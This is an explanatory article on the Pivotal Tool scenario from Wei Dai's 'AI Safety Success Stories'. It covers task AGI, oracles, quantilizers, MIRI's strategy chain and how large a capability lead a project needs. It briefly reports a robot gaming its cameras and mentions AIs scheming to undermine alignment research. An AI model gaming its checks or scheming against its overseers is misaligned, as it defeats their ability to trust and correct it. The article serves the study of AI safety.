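# The Pivotal Tool Scenario in Wei Dai's "AI Safety 'Success Stories'"

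## Wei Dai's five success stories and the place of the Pivotal Tool

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from doing serious harm, including human extinction. Much of the field deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In the Pivotal Tool scenario, one way the arrival of AGI could go well, people build a powerful but limited AI and use it for one decisive act, after which it stops and waits for instructions. The name comes from "AI Safety 'Success Stories'", a short post that Wei Dai published on the forum LessWrong on 7 September 2019 (UTC).

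Dai is a computer engineer, best known for the cryptographic library Crypto++ and for b-money, a 1998 proposal for electronic cash that the bitcoin white paper cites. He has discussed AI and its risks online for decades, first on mailing lists such as SL4, where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom also wrote, and later on LessWrong.

Dai complained in 2019 that AI safety researchers used the same words for different goals. Many described their long-term aim as building "safe and efficient AIs", or something similar, but one might mean a machine that runs the world well without supervision and another a machine that does nothing unless asked. His remedy was to ask each researcher for a success story, a scenario in which their line of research helps bring about a good outcome. These stories clarify what each researcher is aiming for and let people compare research programmes by ambition and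 difficulty, which Dai hoped would help groups working on AI risk to coordinate. In the comments, he credited the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah with first using "success story" in this sense.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Some of Dai's vocabulary comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Bostrom sorted possible advanced AIs by how people would use them. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world in pursuit of broad and possibly very long-range goals. Bostrom thought the types differed in how people would try to keep control of them, but not much in what they could ultimately bring about, since a capable enough oracle could tell its owners how to build a genie or a sovereign.

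An AI is corrigible if it lets its human operators correct it, redirect it and shut it down. A task AGI follows human orders of limited scope, so it closely resembles Bostrom's genie. The term comes from Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, explained their ideas. A pivotal act, also an Arbital term, is an action that settles or drastically raises the chance of a good long-run outcome.

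### The five stories

Dai had heard the stories from other people over the years, and he listed them in roughly the order he came across them.

The oldest story is the Sovereign Singleton, also known as Friendly AI. A superhumanly intelligent AGI takes over the world and optimizes it according to a specification of human values. The specification can be indirect, such as a procedure for working out what people value rather than a list of values. "Singleton" is Bostrom's word for a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order that no rival can challenge.

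The next story is the Pivotal Tool, which Dai defined as "an oracle or task AGI" that people can use "to perform a pivotal but limited act", after which it "stops to wait for further instructions". People using an oracle have to carry out the act themselves based on its answers, while a task AGI could do more of the work directly.

Dai's definition describes an AI that acts and then stops, without saying that the act secures the future. "Pivotal" implies that the act greatly improves the odds, but the definition leaves open what the people who still control the AI do next, a question that also came up in the comments on the post. The Sovereign Singleton story does cover the long-term outcome, good or bad, because its AI keeps optimizing the world indefinitely.

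A Corrigible Contender is a semi-autonomous AGI that has no long-term preferences of its own and acts on its understanding of what some person or group wants in the short term. It shares the world with comparable AGIs that answer to other users, and perhaps with unaligned AGIs, whose goals conflict with what people want. No single moment decides its success, which requires it to keep up with all of these AGIs in the competition for resources and, in the end, for influence over the future of the universe.

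The Interim Quality-of-Life Improver story depends mainly on world powers agreeing to limit the development or deployment of AI, which gives safety researchers time to learn how to build an AGI that is very safe and highly capable. In the meantime, people use relatively safe, limited AIs to cure diseases and solve pressing scientific and technical problems. Dai thought that offering these benefits during the wait might be politically wise, morally right, or both. He believed he got the idea from Shah. Shah replied that his own version left open how much coordination the world would need, which might be very little or a lot.

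In the last story, the Research Assistant, a project somewhat ahead of its competitors builds AIs that help with safety or capability research, and so turns a small lead into a larger one. The assistant might be an oracle, an imitation of a human researcher, or even a narrow system that earns money for the project to spend on computing power and staff. Dai expected this story to be a step toward one of the others. The Pivotal Tool is an obvious candidate, because it needs a large lead and its definition does not include a way of getting one.

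### The comparison table

Dai then rated the stories on seven dimensions:

| | Sovereign Singleton | Pivotal Tool | Corrigible Contender | Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | Research Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of autonomy | High | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Difficulty of the safety problems | Very High | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Dependence on human safety | Low | High | High | Medium | Medium |
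| Capability advantage required | High | High | None | None | Low |
| Capability trade-off for safety tolerated | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Some |
| Strong global coordination assumed | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Access controlled | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

He also coloured the cells by how hard each condition is to meet, from green (relatively easy) through yellow and pink to violet (hardest). The colours matter because whether "High" is good or bad depends on the condition. A high required advantage, for example, makes a story harder to realise, because some project has to achieve it.

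Autonomy is the opposite of having a human in the loop to direct or approve what the system does. The Pivotal Tool has Low autonomy, since people choose the act and the system waits once it has finished.

The difficulty row gives Dai's estimate of how hard the AI safety problems are that each story requires solving. He rated the Pivotal Tool Medium. He gave no reasons for individual cells, but the ordering is easy to reconstruct. The builders of a sovereign have to get human values, or a procedure for finding them, right, and may have no chance to fix a mistake. The builders of a tool need it to carry out a limited order safely. That is still harder than making a safe Quality-of-Life Improver, because a system capable of a pivotal act could also do enormous damage.

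Dai used "human safety" to mean how far people can be trusted to judge and act well when they hold great power or face very new situations, and the row records how much each story depends on it. In a later comment on AI developers' plans, Dai asked why anyone should expect the developers, or the governments able to coerce them, to steer their systems in a good direction. He wrote that power, persuasion or "distributional shift" might corrupt them, or that they might not be benevolent to begin with. Distributional shift is a machine learning term for conditions unlike those in which a system, here a person's judgement, was formed. The Pivotal Tool is rated High, and at least one reader disputed that rating.

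The required capability advantage is how much more capable the safe AI must be than other agents in the world. Dai again gave the Pivotal Tool a rating of High, so the project's AI needs a large lead over its competitors' AIs.

Safety measures often make an AI less capable than an unaligned one that somebody else could build with similar resources and technology. The trade-off row in Dai's table shows whether a story can still succeed with a less capable AI, and the Pivotal Tool can. It does so without assuming strong global coordination to prevent unaligned competitors from arising. The table also marks the Pivotal Tool "Yes" for controlled access, which means that only a small number of people get to use the safe AI.

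The entries on lead, trade-offs and coordination depend on one another. A project can accept safety measures that reduce its AI's capability if it is far ahead, as in the Sovereign Singleton and Pivotal Tool stories, or if an international agreement restrains everyone else, as in the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver story. The Corrigible Contender has neither protection, so a safety measure that slows it down could lose it the competition, and Dai answered No to whether it can tolerate such a trade-off. The Research Assistant has a small lead and can tolerate some loss of capability.

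In explaining the trade-off row, Dai wrote that a story can tolerate the loss if, for example, it depends on gaining a large early lead "and then preventing any subsequent competitors from arising". The Sovereign Singleton prevents competitors by definition, since the AI has taken over the world. The Pivotal Tool's definition doesn't guarantee this, because a "pivotal but limited act" might improve the odds in some other way and leave rivals free to catch up while the tool sits idle. The Yes in the Pivotal Tool column is therefore best supported if the act blocks later competitors.

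The Pivotal Tool and the Sovereign Singleton have the same last four entries: both need a large lead, both can accept some loss of capability for safety, neither assumes coordination, and both restrict access to a few people. They differ in the first three. Compared with the sovereign, the tool lowers autonomy from High to Low and difficulty from Very High to Medium, but raises reliance on human safety from Low to High. On Dai's ratings, the tool's appeal is that it makes the technical problem easier, but it depends more on the character and judgement of whoever controls it.

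The ratings are one person's estimates, each given in one or two words. Dai called the difficulty row subjective and asked readers to disagree in the comments. He also called the human safety row subjective, and added that different stories depend on different aspects of human safety, so the same rating can describe different dangers. For example, the Pivotal Tool and the Corrigible Contender are both rated High in that row, but the first puts a few people in charge of an unrivaled AI, while the second spreads AGIs among many competing users. One reader later suggested lowering the Contender to Medium because they thought its AI would follow what its users would want on reflection, and so depend less on what they happen to ask for. The Pivotal Tool would then be the only one of the five stories rated High in that row.

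Dai left out two recombinations, the Sovereign Contender and the Corrigible Singleton, to save space. The Corrigible Singleton is arguably the closest to the Pivotal Tool. It is an AI without rivals that remains under human correction but keeps working. He also omitted Comprehensive AI Services, Eric Drexler's vision of a future where many specialized AI services together do what others expect of a single AGI. Dai could not picture it as a success story clearly enough to fill in its cells in the table, and he was not sure that any safety researcher was aiming for it.

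### Reception

Five weeks later, on 14 October 2019, Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* carried a summary and opinion by a contributor, Matthew. He did not think the list was complete, but he thought it brought researchers much closer to being able to ask of an approach, "Where exactly does this help us?" He guessed that most research does very little for the long run, so he valued the exercise as a way to set priorities.

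Donald Hobson, a commenter on the post, doubted that the stories could sort current research neatly. He argued that most technical work could contribute to most of the stories because the field was so young. The reply was partial agreement, with exceptions such as work on safe oracle designs, which seemed to be motivated mainly by the Pivotal Tool story.

Readers who returned to the post for LessWrong's review of the year's writing praised it. One called it an excellent overview and a piece of strategy research in its own right, and wanted someone to expand it into a book or website. Another found it calming to see the usual hopes laid out separately, but could not tell whether people in the field had any use for it, and asked for a survey of which organizations were pursuing which story. The post did less well in the wider vote. According to the *2019 Review* results, 88 voters evaluated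 116 posts, and Dai's was not in the top fifteen among the site's higher-karma voters.

The more substantial criticism concerned what a success story includes. One commenter asked whether the term covers only how the AI develops or also who deploys it and how. Another answered that the controlled access row covers at least part of the deployment, but added that Dai had named each story after the kind of AI in it, so "Sovereign Singleton" can mean either the AI alone or the AI together with the other conditions needed for it to lead to a win, such as a very fast jump in AI capability. *Any further work on AI Safety Success Stories?*, an October 2022 question on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly says that Dai's post is mostly about the form AI will take and leaves out the pathways by which civilization gets there.

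The ambiguity is a particular problem for the Pivotal Tool. A team could build the machine Dai defines and still have no success story if a competitor was only a month behind, if nobody could find an act that was both limited and pivotal, or if the people in charge used the machine badly.

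## A limited AI that carries out a task and then stops

The standard example of a task for this kind of AI is painting all the cars on Earth pink. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) uses this silly task to show how much an AI has to get right before anyone can trust it to paint the cars and do nothing else. Painting cars pink would not make the future safer, but a task that could would go through the same stages.

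### One order from start to finish

The operators first have to communicate the goal to the AI, which is hard. If they hold a picture of a pink car in front of a webcam and tell the AI to "do this", it receives only pixels. It might learn to seek more pink pixels in the camera feed, or to make people photograph cars. In a comment on Yudkowsky's page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a real case he had heard about from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. A robot that was supposed to put a block in a slot held the block where it only appeared to the cameras to be in the slot.

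Next the AI looks for anything unclear in the order and asks about it, such as whether toy cars count. To do this it has to notice the ambiguity. Suppose its training pictures show camouflaged tanks on sunny days and empty forests on cloudy ones. The simplest rule that separates the two sets is brightness, and a system that stops at the simplest rule will never ask whether its users meant tanks.

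The AI then makes a plan, which should use no more resources than the job needs. The AI should check with its operators before it develops a new technology or takes control of anything new. The plan also has to avoid using poisonous paint, even if it is cheaper, and running over people who stand between the painter and the car.

While the AI acts, the operators need an abort button that stops everything the AI has started. If the AI has released tiny self-replicating machines to do the painting, the button has to switch those off too.

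The last part of Dai's definition is that the AI stops, which has to mean more than the program itself stopping. An AI has not stopped in any useful sense if it shuts down after building a second AI that then fills the reachable universe with pink cars.

### Why this might be easier than a sovereign

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives four reasons to expect a task AGI to be easier to make safe than a sovereign, and the car example illustrates most of them. The AI can ask its users questions before and during the work. Its power can be limited to what the job requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Its tasks can be completed within a limited region of space and time, with limited effort. Its goal should also be easier to specify. It is hard to explain "cure cancer" to an AI so that it doesn't kill patients or cause other damage, but perhaps easier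 than explaining everything people value.

Each reason depends on a condition. Asking questions helps only if the AI recognizes an ambiguity, and a task ends only if the AI doesn't see extra effort as continually improving the result. The last reason also requires that the users have found a task that is valuable enough and simple enough to describe.

Arbital distinguishes three subtypes, each of which leaves out something dangerous. The first is Bostrom's oracle, which answers questions, perhaps only certain ones. The second is a known-algorithm AI, which modifies itself very little or not at all, so its algorithms and representations of the world stay mostly known and stable. The third is a behaviorist genie, which may understand the material world well enough to invent nanotechnology but models human minds only crudely or not at all. This last restriction is presumably attractive because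 an AI with little grasp of how people think would have trouble manipulating them.

### Why a limited goal does not make a limited AI

The obvious way to build a limited AI is to cap its reward. Give it 1 if the task is done and 0 otherwise, so that a thousand extra pink cars earn it nothing. The trouble is that an AI acting in the real world is never certain that it has succeeded. With this reward, the expected value of a plan is simply its probability of success:

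expected reward = 1 × P(success) + 0 × P(failure) = P(success)

A maximizer, meaning an AI that always picks the plan with the highest expected reward, prefers a plan that works with probability 99.9% to one that works with probability 99%, however many more resources the first plan takes. It will therefore use whatever resources it can get to reduce the remaining chance of failure. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a MIRI research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), describes an AI told to make only 1,000 paperclips. The AI uses every resource it has to make sure that there are 1,000 and that its sensors have no faults.

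Bostrom suggested satisficing instead, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon in which the AI accepts any plan that is good enough. This permits modest plans but, as Bostrom acknowledged, doesn't rule out extreme ones. If a satisficer is told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success, the first plan it considers may be to make as many as physics allows, which would meet the requirement. A plan to rewrite itself as a maximizer might also qualify, since maximizers tend to meet such requirements.

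A penalty on side effects has a different weakness. One version penalizes the difference between the world after the AI's plan and the world if the AI had done nothing. Taylor and colleagues point out that this measure doesn't distinguish an unwanted side effect from the intended benefit. An AI that builds a house under this penalty might score better by keeping the owner from moving in. This looks especially awkward for a Pivotal Tool, because a pivotal act is meant to change the future a great deal. A usable penalty would have to allow that enormous change while forbidding other effects.

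Designers could also limit what the AI is able to do. Yudkowsky's *Limited AGI* (last updated in 2017) describes the aim as avoiding dangerous searches, rather than ensuring that they return safe answers. He saw two obstacles. Greater power helps with almost any goal, so designers would have to remove the incentive to acquire it in many different places. An AI can also often work out a forbidden skill from more general ones it already has.

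### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a way to make the choice of plan itself less extreme. Her quantilizer starts from a probability distribution over actions, γ, that people consider fairly safe. For example, γ might give each action the probability that a human would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected reward, keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to a fraction q, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under γ. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top 1% of ordinary behaviour.

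This gives a guarantee against harms that nobody has thought of. Let c(a) be the harm done by action a, which can be zero but not negative. The quantilizer takes each action it has kept with probability γ(a)/q, so

expected harm = (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a), summed over the kept actions

The same sum over *all* actions is the expected harm of ordinary behaviour, and it is at least as large. The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the ordinary level. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes Taylor's work, gives this factor as 10 at q = 0.1 and 100 at q = 0.01. If one ordinary action in a million causes a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000 choices. A maximizer has no such limit, because it takes the top-ranked action no matter how rare or harmful that action is.

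Now suppose the task is so hard that an action drawn from γ has only a tiny probability p of succeeding. The quantilizer's chance of success is at most p/q, so to be confident of success it needs a q about as small as p. If only one ordinary action in a billion would accomplish the pivotal act, q has to be about one in a billion, and the guarantee then allows up to a billion times the ordinary level of harm. To guarantee a risk of disaster below 1%, fewer than one ordinary action in 100 billion could be disastrous. The bound still holds, but it is useful only if disasters are far rarer than successes in ordinary behaviour, and there is no particular reason to expect this when success takes an act powerful enough to be pivotal.

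Taylor and colleagues called a version of this the main problem with quantilizers. Designers need a distribution γ whose top 1% of actions are likely to solve the task, while an action drawn at random from all of γ is still safe. Such a distribution is difficult to define.

The risk compounds when a quantilizer makes repeated choices. Each choice can raise the probability of a harmful step by a factor of 1/q, so a series of n choices can raise the probability of a particular harmful sequence by (1/q)ⁿ. With q = 0.1, ten choices allow a factor of ten billion. To avoid this on a long project, the quantilizer would need to choose a whole plan at once, and somebody would then need a trustworthy γ over whole plans.

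There is also some disagreement about whether a quantilizer would remain one. MIRI argued that it could avoid the satisficer's tendency to hand the job to a maximizer, provided that such a handover is very unlikely under γ. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems with agents that are part of the world they reason about, argues that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both points can be true, because the protection comes from the rarity of the handover under γ and weakens as q shrinks. The handover is also not obviously rare, since many people now build powerful optimizers professionally, and it would not be very unlikely under a γ based on their behaviour.

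Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects both satisficers and quantilizers, arguing that they limit an agent's planning and execution across the board and are unlikely to add enough safety to justify the lost capability. It is more favourable to myopic training, in which outcomes beyond a set time horizon do not affect what the system learns. The loss of capability matters less for a Pivotal Tool than for a commercial product, because in Dai's story the project is far enough ahead to accept a weaker AI. Even a very large lead, however, would not remove the difficulty with extraordinary actions.

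### MIRI's chain and the minimal aligned AGI

MIRI (2017) set out where a limited AI fits in a larger strategy in its appeal for donations that year. It started from a good outcome, asked what would most likely have brought it about, and repeated the question until it reached something people could work on at the time. The result was a chain of eight conditions, each of which depends on the next:

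1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future would be and brings it about.
2. It first has a stable period, in which people can gain the knowledge and judgement this takes.
3. Before that, the acute risk period ends. This is the time during which newly built AGI could cause an existential catastrophe.
4. People end it with some risk-mitigating technology.
5. Task-directed AGI systems develop that technology by automating a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks.
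6. Developers build a *minimal aligned AGI*, with the bare minimum of capabilities for ending the acute risk period.
7. The developers belong to a trustworthy, security-conscious project with a technological edge, and they understand in detail how their system solves problems.
8. Leading researchers steer early on toward kinds of AGI that are relatively easy to understand and align.

The Pivotal Tool corresponds to conditions 4 to 6, in the middle of the chain. The chain is MIRI's account of the most likely route to a good outcome, not a forecast that one will happen. It also wasn't MIRI's plan for itself, although some readers took it that way. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, a follow-up post, explains that MIRI was working on the eighth condition and was not trying to develop AGI.

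The same post deals with a more serious misreading. At least two people had read "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI", and thought MIRI was advising developers to do as little alignment work as they could get away with before deploying. "Minimal" refers to the system's capabilities. In a note that MIRI added to its original page, staff member Rob Bensinger wrote that developers should make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and *also* give it no more capability than it needs. Each extra capability has to be aligned too, and adds another way for the system to fail.

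So weakness is an additional precaution, and the system should still fail safely if it turns out much smarter than its builders intended. One reader asked whether a team that can't fix some flaw, but expects it to appear only at a larger scale, could run the system at a smaller one. The reply was that a team relying heavily on this with its first AGI is probably in a really bad state. The more promising designs do not search for solutions to problems their operators don't want solved, which is much more reassuring than a system that searches for them and fails only because it lacks the hardware.

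Another reader was unsure whether the minimal aligned AGI was the task AGI or a separate machine that would build it. The fifth and sixth conditions make most sense if they describe what people use a single system for and how capable they make it.

### How much easier than a sovereign?

Arbital ranks the two as Dai does, but in much grimmer words, suggesting that turning from a sovereign to a task AGI might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Dai's "Medium" rating for the tool is best read as relative to the other stories, not as a claim that anyone is close to a solution.

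Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the size of the gap in the comments on Arbital's page. Yudkowsky thought it more than 50% likely that a sovereign is much harder to build, and that it is much harder to *know* one has built it. He also gave some probability to the less encouraging possibility that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything its makers specify and to keep doing it as it changes itself. In that case, going on to a sovereign would add only about 1% to the difficulty.

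Christiano doubted that waiting for human orders made an AI much safer. He proposed changing any safe genie so that it consults a person only occasionally and otherwise acts on its prediction of what the person would say. The altered version should fail catastrophically only if a prediction is wrong or the original genie would have failed too, and he expected most wrong predictions to do little harm. The original needs a person for every medium- or long-term decision, which puts it at a huge disadvantage. Yudkowsky replied that this argument assumed the hard part was already solved. An AI that searches for proposals its users would approve may find one that they approve by mistake and that kills them.

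The disadvantage Christiano had in mind would ruin a Corrigible Contender, which has to keep up with rivals indefinitely, but a project with a large lead and a single job to do would have time to stop and ask. His argument is therefore stronger against genies as a general model for AI than against the Pivotal Tool.

In a later LessWrong discussion, one participant made a case for reversing the ranking. They argued that an agent's goals are a natural concept with a fairly short mathematical description, while "no undesirable side effects" is much more complex than it sounds. On that view, a machine that works out and pursues what people want could be easier to specify than one that safely puts a strawberry on a plate. Yudkowsky answered that people don't have a neat set of goals that a machine could read off, and that learning what they would want in unfamiliar situations is much harder than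 making an AI accept correction.

Even so, he advised researchers to think about sovereigns first. A sovereign has nobody to catch its mistakes, so researchers have to consider the whole list of alignment problems. They can then check which ones a particular task AGI makes easier. Researchers who begin with the task AGI may dismiss problems too soon.

His own organization, MIRI, followed roughly that order. In October 2013, in a conversation that MIRI (2014) published the following January, Yudkowsky said that civilization didn't seem to be handling the problem of Friendly AI, "so our mission: just go do it". He added that the work did not have to happen in MIRI's basement. Dai, who had argued against the plan at the time, later wrote that the planned AI was what people came to call a sovereign. By March 2016 Yudkowsky reported that MIRI and related organizations had "recently become more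 interested" in technical work on task AGI. The emphasis therefore changed between late 2013 and early 2016, and by the end of 2017 MIRI's public strategy put task-directed systems at the centre of its most likely path to success. A commenter who later outlined MIRI's successive plans dated the switch to about 2016 and attributed it to deep learning, which seemed to bring AGI closer and leave too little time to align a sovereign. MIRI was slow to give reasons. A reader of *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* complained that it had never explained the move, and noted that Dai had raised the same point.

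### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, is a recent advocate of the oracle. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part generates theories to account for the data, another answers questions from those theories, and both estimate their uncertainty. If the design works, the system has no goal of its own, so it has no reason to keep pursuing a task for ever smaller gains. The paper also suggests using it as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm. As a Pivotal Tool, it would leave the act to people, or to a separate agent that someone would still have to make safe.

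## The pivotal act and the capability lead it needs

Arbital's *Pivotal act* now defines the term as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". The definition was wider when Dai linked to the page in September 2019. It covered any event that settled a win or a loss, or drastically changed the odds of either, so an AI that destroyed the world would also have performed a pivotal act. In November 2021 someone who often used the term complained that this made simple questions confusing. Their answer to "how hard are pivotal acts?" depended on whether disasters counted, because destroying the world looked much easier than saving it. Yudkowsky let them edit the page to limit the term to good events.

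Arbital calls the definition "guarded" because it is deliberately narrow, to deter people who have reasons to stretch it. Suppose a funder offers grants for AI safety. A researcher who wants to write a paper they are sure they can finish might choose the topic of robot trucks putting drivers out of work. They could argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Every step might be true, but truck drivers' jobs are one small influence among many on relations between countries.

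Arbital illustrates what counts as pivotal by comparing AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up. Aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for disastrous. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, even though the dealing continues, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. The distinction is strange on expected value alone, since even one more percentage point of chance at a good future is worth an enormous amount. Arbital argues that nobody can put solid numbers on such effects, and that a looser definition would let people call almost any research they already wanted to do pivotal.

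### What would count

Arbital's list of pivotal acts for a task AGI includes uploading people, which means scanning their brains and running them as software. In its example, a behaviorist genie, which knows little about human minds, builds the equipment. The operators upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, so each gets through about 27 years of thinking in a day. The researchers still have to solve the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI to reliably do what people intend, and they may fail. The act is pivotal because the speedup lets them take their time, when at ordinary speed they would be in a race with everyone else.

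A task AGI could also prevent anyone from building a hostile superintelligence, for example by disabling the computer hardware of every rival project. Arbital adds that, in the nice case, the prevention is temporary and the collateral damage is acceptable. Arbital also lists nanotechnology, if it gives the operators a direct route to another pivotal act. Making people smarter counts as a pivotal act only if the smartest of them become clearly smarter than any unenhanced person. Gene therapy that raises everyone to an IQ of 120 is a borderline case, and so is a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies.

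Curing cancer doesn't count as a pivotal act, and neither does making a billion dollars on the stock market or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

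Arbital was right that proving the Riemann Hypothesis wouldn't resolve the alignment problem, but the proof is evidence of how far AI has come. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky calling the problem the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", one that people had named in advance for three decades. Yudkowsky expected the methods to work on anything with a definite test, including making better AI. He compared the news to a company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is too weak for a bomb but comes from a process that might soon go further. The proof isn't a pivotal act, but it suggests that an AI capable of one may be close.

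### Why a plainly safe AI has no known pivotal use

According to Arbital, the central question for limited AI is which pivotal act would let people build an AI that does that act, leaves other things alone, and is much safer as a result. Safety alone is easy, since a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it is perfectly safe. But most interesting tasks seem to need general cognitive abilities, and many goals require a detailed grasp of what people value. The reader who disputed Dai's human safety rating gave a sample order for the power to shut down unsafe AI projects with as little disruption as possible. It ends "Interpret all of this in the way I intend," which would require solving most of the alignment problem.

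Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* begins with a dialogue about how to design a safe AI. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, and Bob objects that its makers might fail to give it a stable goal of doing nothing else. After more objections, they arrive at an AI that can only output proofs of theorems its operators chose beforehand, within the standard axioms of set theory. A program checks each proof and then discards it. People learn only that the theorem is provable, so the AI has no channel for persuading them of anything.

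The checking part of this design is now practical. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran several checkers on the Riemann proof, including two that have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. They used an inert export that any malicious code in the source files could not reach. But the design still has no known pivotal use. If Claude had been this kind of oracle, mathematicians would have learned only that the Riemann hypothesis was true, not why. According to Arbital, the oracle could advance mathematics, which helps alignment research, but this would be one more small contribution among many. Arbital also says that MIRI would make the oracle a high priority if anyone thought of a pivotal use for it.

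In his essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky later argued that people should stop expecting to find a "pivotal weak act". The AI would have to be weak enough to be safe without further precautions, yet strong enough to stop any other AGI from destroying the world a year later, and the act would have to be something people couldn't already do without AI. He concluded that "nothing like that exists", because preventing every other AGI takes a lot of power, and nothing that powerful is weak enough to be safe without further precautions. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch quotes this passage in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022).

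I think this is convincing as far as weakness goes.

It allows for a powerful AI that is safe for some other reason, such as a design that never searches for dangerous plans. But making a powerful system safe this way takes time, which a project has only if its competitors are well behind.

### What the lead pays for

In Dai's story, the project's large lead covers the cost of making its AI safe. A simple model shows how much safety work a given lead allows. Let L be the project's lead in months, s the delay that safety work causes, and a the time it takes to carry out the act. The project finishes before its nearest rival catches up if

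s + a < L

If the pivotal act takes three months, developers with a twelve-month lead can spend almost nine months on safety, but developers with a two-month lead would be too late even if they did no safety work. If the act blocks later competitors, the project needs a long enough lead only once.

Uploading, by contrast, leaves the competitors in place but lets researchers do more thinking in the time that remains. If a rival is one month behind when fifty uploaded researchers start work, each researcher has more than 800 years of thinking time before the rival catches up.

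A Corrigible Contender may have no lead to give up, and it has to keep up indefinitely, so even a small slowdown from safety measures compounds. Suppose these measures slow the growth of its resources to 9% a year while a less careful rival's grow at 10%. If they start equal, the Contender has 63% of the rival's resources after 50 years and 40% after a century. A Pivotal Tool project could easily tolerate such a small slowdown, since it only has to stay ahead until the act is done.

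### Turning a small lead into a large one

Dai did not rate the Research Assistant story as highly demanding in any respect. He noted that his table made the story look like an especially attractive stepping stone to a more definitive success, and asked whether that conclusion was justified.

In November 2019, another LessWrong user, who shared Dai's intuition that people had neglected this path, took up the question in *What AI safety problems need solving for safe AI research assistants?* The post is about assistants built without reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions. The simplest assistant would sort articles on alignment by topic. A chatbot that attacks safety proposals, or a program that fairly summarizes a long argument, seemed possible with current or near-future technology. The most advanced assistant would invent designs for a Friendly AI and try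 to break them.

One commenter worried that assistants would mislead researchers unless they gave well-calibrated estimates of their own uncertainty. The post's author thought a badly calibrated assistant could still be useful, because researchers would waste some time on flaws it exaggerated but would still learn of flaws they had never considered, even if it played them down. Another commenter raised inner alignment, the problem that training may produce a system with goals its developers never chose. The author doubted this would happen without reinforcement learning or some unintended optimization process inside the system, and the two did not settle the matter.

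The answer to Dai's question depends on which kind of assistant he had in mind. His Low rating for difficulty fits a program that sorts articles, but such a program wouldn't enlarge a lead much. An AI that designs other AIs might enlarge it more, but it raises many of the same safety problems as the Pivotal Tool.

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks there is "a real shot" at doing this safely. He is most optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, which could then help them automate the more conceptual work. People would also have to prevent AIs from scheming to undermine the research, or get good work out of AIs that do scheme. Carlsmith warns that AI labour could speed up capabilities while safety still depends on slow, scarce humans.

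Assistants that speed up AI projects can shrink a lead as well as enlarge it. Suppose a rival is eight weeks of work behind, and both projects get assistants that make them four times as fast. The rival now needs only two weeks to cover the same ground. Safety researchers who still work at the old speed have lost six weeks, even though the rival has just as much work to catch up on as before.

### The gap between developers in late 2026

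Recent mathematics gives some idea of how close the leading developers are to each other. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof begins on 6 October 2026 with an argument that, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had announced that day. By 16 November, Alpöge and Claude had proved an even more general result. One company's published idea had helped its competitor solve the problem within six weeks.

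The same thing happened with the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI released a solution in September. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one on 20 November, as Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

These results suggest a gap of weeks or a few months, at least in mathematics. A company may have much stronger systems that it hasn't shown anyone, so the results are an imperfect guide to the lead that matters for a pivotal act. Still, they give no sign that any developer has the large lead Dai's story requires. A project with a lead of only two months would need to finish both its safety work and the act in that time.

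They also show AI doing a large part of a research project inside a leading company. Alpöge chose the direction and found a simpler case to imitate, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He had not yet mastered much of the mathematics in the finished argument. A proof checker can catch every error in work like this, which makes it easier to hand over to AI than most research on AI safety. The project doesn't measure AI's share of research on AI itself. But if several developers can hand over that research at about the same time, the Research Assistant may speed them all up without giving any of them a much larger lead.

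### Critch's objection to planning the act

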